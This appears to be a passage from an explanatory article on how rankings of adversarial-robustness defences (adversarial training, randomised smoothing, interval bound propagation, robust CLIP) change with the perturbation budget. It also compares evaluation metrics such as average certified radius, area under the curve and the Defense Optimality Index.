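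The gain is also modest at the reference budget. De Jorge and colleagues trained networks at 8, 12 and 16/255 and attacked them all at 8/255. N-FGSM's accuracy under attack was 48.1%, 50.2% and 46.5% respectively, while its clean accuracy fell from 80.6% to 71.5% and then 63.2%. GradAlign followed the same pattern. MultiGrad, which averages gradients from several random points, gained almost three points when trained at 12/255 but collapsed to zero when trained at 16/255. In Addepalli and colleagues' tests, training PGD-AT at 10/255 added only 0.1 points against attacks at 8/255. A defender who expects attacks at 8/255 can thus gain two or three points by training at 12/255, but may lose about nine on clean images.

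### One network for several budgets

If the attack budget is unknown, a defender can draw a new training budget at random for each batch. Hou and Liu compared PGD-AT at a fixed 8/255 with PGD-AT at random budgets up to 8/255. Random budgets raised clean accuracy from 84.1% to 87.6% and accuracy at 4/255 from 65.7% to 67.0%, but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 43.1% to 39.2%. The ranking of the two methods therefore reverses between 4/255 and 8/255.

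Their own network, TCN, takes the budget as an input and adjusts itself. At chosen layers it replaces the internal values h with

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot h + B(\varepsilon)$$

where a small extra network computes the scaling Γ and the shift B from ε. One set of weights can then act like many separately trained networks, for 4.6% more parameters. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, TCN comes close to the best fixed-budget network at each test budget or beats it. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the wider TCN scores only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that budget.

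TCN's results also differ from an ordinary robustness curve because, in Hou and Liu's main comparison, the defender gives TCN the attacker's budget at each test, so every point comes from a different setting of the network. A real defender would have to guess the budget, and the curve for any one guess could be lower.

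## Do provable guarantees change places too?

Certified defences also change rank as the allowed perturbation ε grows. A failed attack can't be the reason, because certified accuracy is a proved lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

If two models' certified accuracy curves cross, the ranking of their guarantees reverses, and no later attack can change that. Their true robust accuracies may still rank in the same order, because one proof can be looser than the other.

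### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and returns the class that f is most likely to give:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If the top class has probability pA and the runner-up has pB, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change g's answer:

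$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The proof uses nothing about f except these two probabilities:

1. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ.
2. Of all classifiers that give class A with probability pA around x, the one that loses most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Around x + δ it still gives class A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).
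3. By the same argument, class B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).
4. Class A stays ahead while the first value exceeds the second. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f answers "frog" on 90% of the noisy copies and "deer" on 5%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, so R is 0.25 × 2.93, or 0.73, which is larger than the ℓ2 reference budget of 0.5.

Evaluators usually assume that one rival class has all the remaining probability, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(pA) and reduces the radius to 0.64. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this simplified formula certifies nothing if pA is one-half or less, although the full formula still can. With pA at 45% and pB at 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

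Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues run f on 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, this bound stays slightly below 1, which caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ.

### Choosing the noise level chooses the curve

Cohen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at each of four noise levels and smoothed it with the same noise. Their certified accuracies cross repeatedly:

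| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

These crossings result from the method. A larger σ increases the radius, but it also hides more of the image, so f makes more mistakes. At the reference budget of 0.5, the classifiers with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 are one point apart. The σ = 0.25 classifier is 11 points better on clean images, and the σ = 0.50 classifier is 22 points better at a radius of 1.0.

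The zeros in the table come from the cap on the radius, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Increasing the number of noisy copies would raise the cap slowly. But the cap doesn't explain every crossing, because σ = 0.50 leads σ = 0.25 by seven points at a radius of 0.75, which is below both their caps.

More noise increases the certified radius only up to a point. If a class occupies a narrow region, strong noise pushes most copies of an input out of that region, and the radius shrinks. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average radius rises with the noise level σ until somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, then falls.

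A small certified radius is also weak evidence of a small margin. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, yet the radius certified by the formula can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### The trouble with average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise the curve as the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. This is the certified counterpart of the average margin and likewise can't show which model leads at a given budget. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that it also rewards the wrong improvements.

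The radius grows very steeply as pA approaches 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image lengthens the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. On a hard image, pA must rise from 0 to 0.76 for the same gain, because an improvement that leaves pA below one-half does not increase the radius.

A classifier that gives every image the same label can have a larger average radius than a much more accurate one. On a balanced dataset with two classes, it is right on half the images, and only the number of noisy copies limits its radius there. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With σ = 1, the single-label classifier has the larger average radius at 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the smaller at 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the larger from 200 copies onwards (0.913 against 0.909 at 200).

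Real training methods show a milder version of the same bias. These are Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5:

| Training method | Average radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
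| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Consistency penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images. The methods' order by average radius is the exact reverse of their order at radius 0.

Sun and colleagues designed the last method specifically to exploit the average radius metric. It discards hard images partway through training, shows the network the easiest images more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on those images. It has the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested.

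Their own breakdown complicates the argument a little. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images without the other two changes left accuracy at radius 0 almost the same (81.2% against 81.3%) and raised it at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Most of the loss on clean images came from the search for harmful noise, so neglecting hard images isn't always the reason accuracy falls at small radii.

The metric has shaped what researchers claim. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that announced a new state of the art with customised models. Seven based that claim on average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real, but a user who expects small perturbations may be better off with plain Gaussian training.

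They propose two replacements. One is to report the best certified accuracy over all values of σ at each radius, provided everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same confidence level. For Cohen and colleagues' classifiers, that gives 83%, 61%, 43%, 32%, 22%, 17% and 14%. This describes a training method fairly, but no single classifier achieves all seven figures, because σ has to be chosen in advance.

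The other proposal is to publish the whole distribution of pA across images, with each image's pA estimated from many noisy copies. One model is then better than another if, at every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its images has a pA above that threshold. At a fixed σ, this is the test for first-order stochastic dominance, applied to certified radii instead of margins.

### Interval bound propagation

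For ℓ∞ budgets, many certified defences compute limits on the network's outputs instead of sampling. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a range from x − ε to x + ε for each colour value and works out a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If a layer has weights W and offsets b, the centres μ and half-widths r of the ranges become

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The image is certified if the correct class is guaranteed to outscore every other class.

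*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. Therefore y also lies between 0 and 2 and is never negative.

Here the final range is exact, but IBP often gives a range that is too wide because it treats neurons as independent. For example, if a network computes x along two paths and subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but for x between −1 and 1, IBP gives a range from −2 to 2.

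Tighter methods such as CROWN and DeepZ track how each neuron depends on the inputs and enclose the ReLU between sloped lines. Complete verifiers split the problem into cases, with each uncertain neuron either on or off, until they reach an answer or run out of time.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that tighter bounds were worse for training, even though they certify more images on an ordinary network. On MNIST at 0.3, training with IBP, the loosest of the three methods compared here, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 70.2% for CROWN and 69.8% for DeepZ.

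With a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound would provably do at least as well, so when it does worse in practice, the problem lies in the optimisation. CROWN, for example, switches between two lower bounds for a ReLU depending on whether more of the neuron's range is below or above zero. A tiny change in the weights can trigger the switch and make CROWN's training loss jump, unlike IBP's, and the gradient does not show that a jump is near.

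### Rankings at 2/255 and 8/255

Most newer methods keep IBP but weaken it:

- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the output, usually moving to pure IBP during training.
- SABR finds an adversarial example and applies IBP only to a small box around it.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS adds SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on a PGD example.

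Mao and colleagues tuned all of these with the same code and network design. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, then searched for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the highest figure that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method:

| Method | Mao and colleagues, 2/255 | 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2/255 | 8/255 |
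|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 35.41% | 64.54% | 35.27% |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 35.11% | – | – |
| SABR | 63.61% | 35.34% | 64.44% | 34.96% |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 35.25% | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 32.59% | 60.94% | 34.41% |
| IBP | 55.99% | 35.28% | 55.99% | 35.35% |

IBP ranks last at 2/255, more than eight points behind MTL-IBP. At 8/255 it ranks third in Mao and colleagues' results and first in Kaulen and colleagues'. In both studies, the methods ranked near it at 8/255 are only tenths of a point apart, so these high ranks mean little. Both groups also tuned their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues got worse results when they tuned on separate images instead.

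The reversal between IBP and CROWN-IBP is better supported, because Mao and colleagues also attacked their networks, which narrows the range for true robust accuracy. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's true robust accuracy on the test images is between 57.11% and 57.28%, and IBP's is between 55.99% and 56.10%. At 8/255, IBP's is between 35.28% and 35.48%, and CROWN-IBP's is between 32.59% and 32.77%. The ranges don't overlap at either budget, so the networks' true robustness changes order along with their guarantees. However, each network was trained for its own budget, so this is a comparison of training methods. Better tuning also cut IBP's lead at 8/255 to about one point.

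The looser bound probably catches up at 8/255 because certification then requires such a constrained network that weakening IBP gains little. Mao and colleagues measured how close each network's IBP ranges come to the best possible ones. At small budgets, the networks with the loosest ranges had the highest certified accuracy. Their weights were less constrained, and the verifier could still handle them. At large budgets, the networks had much tighter ranges, and loosening them no longer reliably helped.

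Kaulen and colleagues found the same pattern within CROWN-IBP. It did best at 2/255 when training kept some weight on the tighter CROWN bounds to the end, and at 8/255 when training finished with almost pure IBP.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduces SortNet, a network in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. So if the top score leads the second by more than 2ε, no ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can reverse their order. SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 56.94% at 2/255, more than seven points below MTL-IBP's, and 40.39% at 8/255, five points above it.

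In 2022 SortNet was ahead of its IBP-based rivals at both budgets. The ranking later reversed at 2/255 because newer work improved IBP-based training mainly at that budget. A leading IBP recipe from 2021 had 52.85% at 2/255 and 34.97% at 8/255. The best IBP-based figures in the table are about 12 points higher at 2/255 and less than half a point higher at 8/255.

### Ensembles with certificates

According to *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020), ADP and other early diversity-based ensembles had no robustness certificates. Randomized smoothing can provide them because its proof works for any classifier. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) confirms that the formula for the certified radius is the same for a smoothed ensemble as for a smoothed single network.

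Averaging several networks' outputs can increase the certified radius by making predictions more consistent under noise. Suppose there are two classes and, under noise, each network's lead for the correct class is normally distributed with the same positive mean and the same variance. If the leads of five networks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them multiplies the standard deviation by √0.6, or about 0.77. The certified radius then grows by 29%, up to the sampling cap. If the mean lead is negative, averaging makes the wrong prediction more consistent instead.

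In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), Horváth, Müller and colleagues found that ensembles of three to ten networks had average certified radii 5% to 21% larger than their best member's. They also report substantially larger radii for images near the decision boundary, so the gain extends beyond the easy images that dominate the average. But in their survey, Sun and colleagues list this method among those that didn't improve certified accuracy at every radius. They report that a 2022 ensemble method by Zhuolin Yang and colleagues did.

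A ten-member ensemble needs a million network runs per certificate, compared with 100,000 for a single network. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes ways to reduce this number by adapting the number of noisy copies to each image. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) proposes putting several prediction heads on one network instead.

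IBP-trained networks look less promising as ensemble members, because they tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six methods on the 10,000 MNIST test images. At a perturbation of 0.1, 93 images could not be certified for any of the six networks, and at 0.3, 452 could not. If the networks failed independently, both numbers would be close to zero. Picking the best network for each image would therefore certify at most 95.5% of images at 0.3, compared with about 94% for a single network.

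### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

Mao and colleagues also trained the same network design with PGD-AT and with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | Budget | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 2/255 | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% |
| EDAC | 2/255 | 89.2% | about 0% | 72.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
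| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 78.7% | about 0% | 35.9% |
| EDAC | 8/255 | 79.0% | about 0% | 42.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |

The zeros are estimates: the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

In accuracy under attack, PGD-AT leads MTL-IBP by almost five points at 2/255 and is level with it at 8/255, while EDAC's lead over MTL-IBP grows from five points to more than six. At the larger budget, certified training therefore catches up with one adversarial training method but not the other. In clean accuracy it falls further behind both, with the gap growing from about 10 points to about 25.

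The gap is much wider when the adversarially trained network is larger. At 8/255, the RobustBench leader scores 73.71% under attack, 33 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Sun and colleagues' best smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 59.3%, while the best model in Scionis and colleagues' tests scores 77.1% under attack.

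## How can defences be ranked without choosing one perturbation size?

Researchers can avoid fixing a single size, but when two curves cross, any ranking has to weigh small perturbations against large ones. The ten-image example from earlier shows how much depends on the weighing. Defence A has a margin of 9/255 on eight images and 0 on two. Defence B has a margin of 14/255 on five images, 4/255 on three and 0 on two. Here is how different measures rank them, with margins and areas in steps of 1/255:

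| Measure | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 80% | 50% | A |
| Accuracy at 12/255 | 0% | 50% | B |
| Average accuracy at 2, 6, 8 and 12/255 | 60% | 57.5% | A |
| Median margin | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Area under the whole curve | 7.2 | 8.2 | B |
| Area up to 8/255 | 6.4 | 5.2 | A |
| Share of budgets up to 14/255 where accuracy is at least the rival's | 64% | 64% | Tie |
| Dominance test | – | – | Not ranked |

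### The full curve and the dominance test

Göpfert et al., Risse et al. and Dong et al. recommend publishing the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. The curve keeps all the information about how large the margins are, but plotting twenty curves together does not rank the defences.

A dominance test compares two defences at every budget and ranks them only if their curves don't cross. Scionis and colleagues tested ten models on ImageNet under ℓ∞, giving 45 pairs. In four pairs, the model that ranks higher at 4/255 ranks lower by average margin, and the curves of a fifth pair visibly cross, so the test can rank at most 40 pairs.

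The strict test also leaves some pairs unranked because of chance. If two defences differ on 10% of 1,000 test images, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is about one percentage point, so a defence whose true accuracy is slightly higher at every budget could still score an image or two lower at one of them. A practical test would ignore reversals smaller than about two percentage points.

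*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) proposes an index that gives a defence partial credit for being ahead over part of the range. For each pair of defences, it takes the share of the range over which one curve is at least as good as the other, then averages over all rivals. The index was designed for random noise, and it first rescales the curves so that differences in height disappear. Even without the rescaling, it ignores the size of a lead. For example, A leads B by 30 points between 4/255 and 9/255, and B leads A by 50 points between 9/255 and 14/255, but A and B tie on the index.

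### Median margin

Schott and colleagues compared MNIST models by median margin, the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%, because it needs no threshold and a few extreme images hardly affect it. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used it for scoring in a public contest between defences and attacks. For each image, the contest took the smallest ℓ2 perturbation found by any of the five best attacks, and a defence's score was the median of these sizes over all images.

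Extreme values matter because attacks sometimes fail. The contest rules replaced a missing adversarial example with a uniform grey image, which can be up to 128/255 away in ℓ∞. One such failure among ten images could add almost 13 steps to an average margin, which is more than defence A's average of 7.2. It would usually move the median much less. The median stops being usable only when attacks fail on more than half the images, and *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) then records it as infinite.

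However, the median still describes only one point on the curve. It is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, whereas a leaderboard reports accuracy at a fixed budget. The two measures can rank defences differently, as they do in Dong and colleagues' results under BIM. RSE, which averages predictions over random noise, has a larger median margin than the certified defence Convex (0.018 against 0.016), but Convex is more accurate at 8/255, or about 0.031 (34.3% against 23.5%). TRADES leads PGD-AT on both measures, even though PGD-AT overtakes it at large budgets.

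### Several stated budgets

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, average over six perturbation sizes. Their score compares a defence's accuracy with the best that adversarial training against the same attack achieves, written ATA:

$$\mathrm{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(\varepsilon_k)}$$

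They also give a rule for choosing the range of perturbation sizes. It runs from the largest size that barely affects an adversarially trained model to the size where such a model falls below 25% accuracy or the images start to confuse people. The upper end therefore depends partly on how good adversarial training was in 2019, and better training would raise it.

*MultiRobustBench* divides by the best accuracy at each strength separately and then averages the ratios. This can reverse the ranking given by dividing the sums, as Kang and colleagues do. Suppose the best achievable accuracy at 2, 6, 8 and 12/255 is 80%, 80%, 80% and 50%. Dividing the sums gives A 82.8 and B 79.3, while averaging the ratios gives A 75.0 and B 81.3. The order changes because averaging the ratios makes a point of accuracy count for more at strengths where every defence does badly.

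Kang and colleagues' score doesn't include accuracy on clean images. Among their ImageNet-100 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the one trained at 16/255 had the highest ℓ∞ score, 89.1, with 74.5% clean accuracy. The one trained at 4/255 scored 72.1 but had 83.9% clean accuracy. A user who expects few attacks might prefer the lower-scoring model.

### The area under the curve

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, which equals the area under the whole curve. If the evaluator stops at a budget T, every margin above T counts as T:

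$$\int_0^T \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[\min(m,T)\big]$$

A's area stops growing at 9/255, where it reaches 7.2. B's area up to T/255 is 1.2 + 0.5T for T between 4 and 14, so it equals A's at T = 12. An evaluator who stops at 8/255 ranks A first, and one who stops at 16/255 ranks B first, so the ranking still depends on a chosen perturbation size, which is now the upper limit.

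More generally, an evaluator can give each budget a weight w(ε), with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\int_0^\infty w(\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Averaging accuracy over budgets with weights w gives the expected accuracy against an attacker whose budget follows the distribution w. A leaderboard at 8/255 puts all the weight on that budget, while the area under the accuracy curve up to T spreads the weight evenly from 0 to T.

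In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) propose scoring a defence by the area under its confidence curve, up to the reference budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. They attack each image at ten evenly spaced perturbation sizes up to that budget. Confidence at each size is the correct class's probability minus the highest wrong-class probability, or zero if the image is misclassified. They call the area the "adversarial hypervolume".

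Hypervolume can rank models very differently from robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network with 61.8% accuracy under attack has a hypervolume of 0.499, while another with 72.4% has 0.429. When Guo and colleagues removed the synthetic images from their own method's training data, accuracy under attack fell from 54.7% to 40.8% but hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They suggest that the network had become overconfident. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a constant changes its probabilities, and so its hypervolume, without changing any label or margin. Hypervolume is therefore a poor basis for ranking defences by robustness.

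### Attack frontier, defence frontier and index

Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the whole curve, and most of their framework is about measuring that area well:

1. They assemble a pool of minimum-norm attacks. Under ℓ∞ it contains three, including a version of APGD that adjusts the budget as it runs, shrinking it after a success and expanding it after a failure. Each attack can also restart from random points or aim at one of the nine most likely wrong classes.
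2. For each image x and model f, they keep the smallest distance that any attack a in the pool A finds. The curve built from these distances is the attack frontier.
3. Running the whole pool is expensive, so they select a cheaper ensemble of attacks that comes close to the frontier.
4. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the set M achieves against this ensemble. These distances form the defence frontier.
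5. They divide each model's area by the area under the defence frontier. The result is the Defense Optimality Index (DOI).

Write d(x; f) for the distance that the ensemble finds. The two frontiers use

$$d_{\text{att}}(x;f)=\min_{a\in A}d_a(x;f),\qquad d_{\text{def}}(x)=\max_{f\in M}d(x;f)$$

and the index is

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho(\varepsilon;f)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

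where ρ is measured robust accuracy and ε_def is the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. No model's curve extends beyond ε_def, so the integrals cover the whole of every curve. The index is therefore a model's average margin divided by the average of d_def.

Suppose defences A and B are wrong on the same two clean images. The best margins are then 14/255 on five images, 9/255 on three and 0 on two, and they average 9.7 steps. A's index is 7.2/9.7, or 74%, and B's is 85%. If A and B are wrong on different clean images, the frontier can be above both curves even at a budget of zero, because it uses the better defence for each image.

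The attack frontier comes from *AttackBench* (2024), which uses it to score attacks. If an attack found no adversarial examples until the frontier reached zero, the area under its curve up to that point would be a rectangle with clean accuracy as its height. An attack's score is the area it removes from this rectangle, divided by the area the frontier removes. If the rectangle's area is 8, the area under the frontier is 4 and the area under the attack's curve is 5, the score is (8 − 5)/(8 − 4), or 75%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that evaluators can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones.

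Scionis and colleagues use the same score to choose their ensemble. At each step, they spend more queries (forward or backward passes through the model) on whichever attack raises the average score most per query. They stop at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They choose the ensembles using 17 models. On the other 13, the largest ℓ∞ ensemble scores 99.6% on average, so it nearly matches the full pool of attacks.

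### Rejecting a weak candidate early

More queries can only shrink the distances that an ensemble finds, so they can only lower a defence's measured curve. An evaluator can therefore reject a new defence early. If its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 queries can't change the order. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues could reject the CIFAR-10 model C9 this way by comparing it with C6. If the curves overlap, the evaluator continues the same run.

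If the candidate has a smaller area than the rival after 4,000 queries, that likewise settles their ranking by area, though the candidate could still lead at some budgets. Neither comparison proves that the candidate is less robust, because an attack outside the ensemble might lower the rival's curve much further. Proving that would require the rival's certified accuracy to exceed the candidate's accuracy under attack.

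### What the index changes

These are the ℓ∞ results for the six ImageNet models and five CIFAR-10 models that lead at the reference budgets of 4/255 and 8/255:

| Model | Developers | AutoAttack accuracy | Rank | Index | Rank by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| I3 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 53.9% | 1 | 75.0 | 4 |
| I9 | Singh and colleagues | 53.8% | 2 | 83.9 | 1 |
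| I10 | Singh and colleagues | 53.0% | 3 | 82.0 | 2 |
| I4 | Singh and colleagues | 51.3% | 4 | 79.5 | 3 |
| I2 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 46.0% | 5 | 65.9 | 6 |
| I1 | Chen and Lee | 45.2% | 6 | 74.1 | 5 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| C4 | Cui and colleagues | 67.8% | 1= | 83.8 | 2 |
| C19 | Wang and colleagues | 67.8% | 1= | 83.7 | 3 |
| C6 | Gowal and colleagues | 66.5% | 3 | 87.7 | 1 |
| C20 | Xu and colleagues | 64.8% | 4 | 79.5 | 5 |
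| C17 | Pang and colleagues | 62.5% | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

I3 is first at 4/255 by one image out of 1,000, but I9's average margin is 12% larger. I9 looks like the better choice for a user who doesn't know the attacker's budget. Choosing between C6 and C4 is harder and would require looking at their curves, because C6's average margin is about 5% larger but it classifies 13 fewer images correctly at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at where along the curve robustness matters for the task.

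The ranking of models barely changes as the number of queries grows. It was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm. The ranking is therefore repeatable with these attacks, but a different kind of attack could still change it.

### Objections to the index

The area under the curve gives equal weight to all budgets, including those at which the correct label may have changed. An image with a margin of 40/255 adds as much to the area as five images with margins of 8/255, although Addepalli and colleagues found that perturbations of 32/255 often change the correct label. Risse and colleagues favour full curves but accept that evaluators still need some way to judge which perturbations are small, especially when curves cross.

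Weights can address this. Suppose the weight is constant up to 8/255 and then falls steadily to zero at 16/255. A's weighted area is then 7.15 and B's is 7.08, so A leads very narrowly, even though B has a clear lead in total area. Ideally, the weights would follow the share of images whose original label is still correct at each budget, but measuring that share requires tests with people, which few datasets have.

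The index also depends on which models are in the set. Adding a much stronger defence raises the frontier and lowers every other model's index, so a score of 84 in one set can't be compared with 84 in another. The existing models still keep their order, because the index divides all their areas by the same number. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed set of models so that scores stay comparable.

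Gradient masking is a more serious problem, because all the attacks in the pool use gradients. A defence that masks its gradients could rank first and lower the other defences' scores. Croce and colleagues keep many such defences off RobustBench, but this means any that really work can't be ranked either. The framework needs only a distance for each image, so evaluators could add attacks that don't use gradients.

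### When a fixed budget is the right choice

A fixed budget makes sense when something outside the evaluation sets the limit. Suppose a service compares each uploaded image with a stored original and rejects any that differ by more than 8/255. Defence A is then the right choice, and B's larger margins on five images give no extra protection.

A single perturbation budget suits comparisons between training methods designed for that budget. Croce and colleagues chose RobustBench's budgets to match the ones used in training. They cite "excessively large perturbations" among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

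Evaluators can also measure one point with fewer queries than a whole curve. On Scionis and colleagues' 13 held-out models, AutoAttack lowered accuracy at the ℓ∞ reference budgets by an average of 0.2 points more than their largest ensemble, using at most 6,691 queries per image compared with the ensemble's 12,000. Under ℓ2, the ensemble was stronger by an average of 1.5 points. At an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, it reduced I3's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack, so attacking at a fixed budget doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

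An evaluator who keeps a fixed budget can still check whether accuracy drops suddenly just beyond it. *MultiRobustBench* includes a "stability constant", the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength between an attack used in training and others of similar strength. If A and B were both trained at 8/255 and tested at every whole step from 6/255 to 10/255, A's constant would be 80 points per step and B's would be zero.

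## Does the same problem arise in language and vision-language models?

Defences for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also change rank as the allowed image perturbation grows. There is no agreed norm for measuring the size of text attacks, so researchers and developers instead limit the amount of added text, the number of attempts or the attacker's computation. Few have compared several defences at several limits.

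### Robust versions of CLIP

Most of the image results concern CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers, so that the list for a photograph of a cat is close to the list for the words "a photo of a cat". CLIP can sort images into classes it wasn't specifically trained on by picking the class whose description is closest. Chat models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use its image network, so a perturbation that fools CLIP can mislead them too.

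Most defences fine-tune the image network on attacked images. TeCoA trains it to match each attacked image to the description of the correct class. FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels. For each image x it minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where φ is the network being trained and φ₀ is the original. The attacked image z should give the same output as the clean image gave before fine-tuning, so chat models built on the original network keep working.

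Schlarmann and colleagues trained each method at 2/255 and at 4/255 and attacked all four networks at both budgets. The chat-model scores below average the accuracy of answers with a caption score that can exceed 100, so they aren't percentages:

| Method and training budget | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | 4/255 | LLaVA, 2/255 | 4/255 | Classification, 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 43.6% | 27.0% |
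| FARE, 2/255 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 45.9% | 32.4% |

As the allowed perturbation grows, four of the six pairs of defences change order in OpenFlamingo, and FARE trained at 2/255 falls from first to last. Only one pair changes order in LLaVA. In classification, TeCoA trained at 4/255 rises from last to second.

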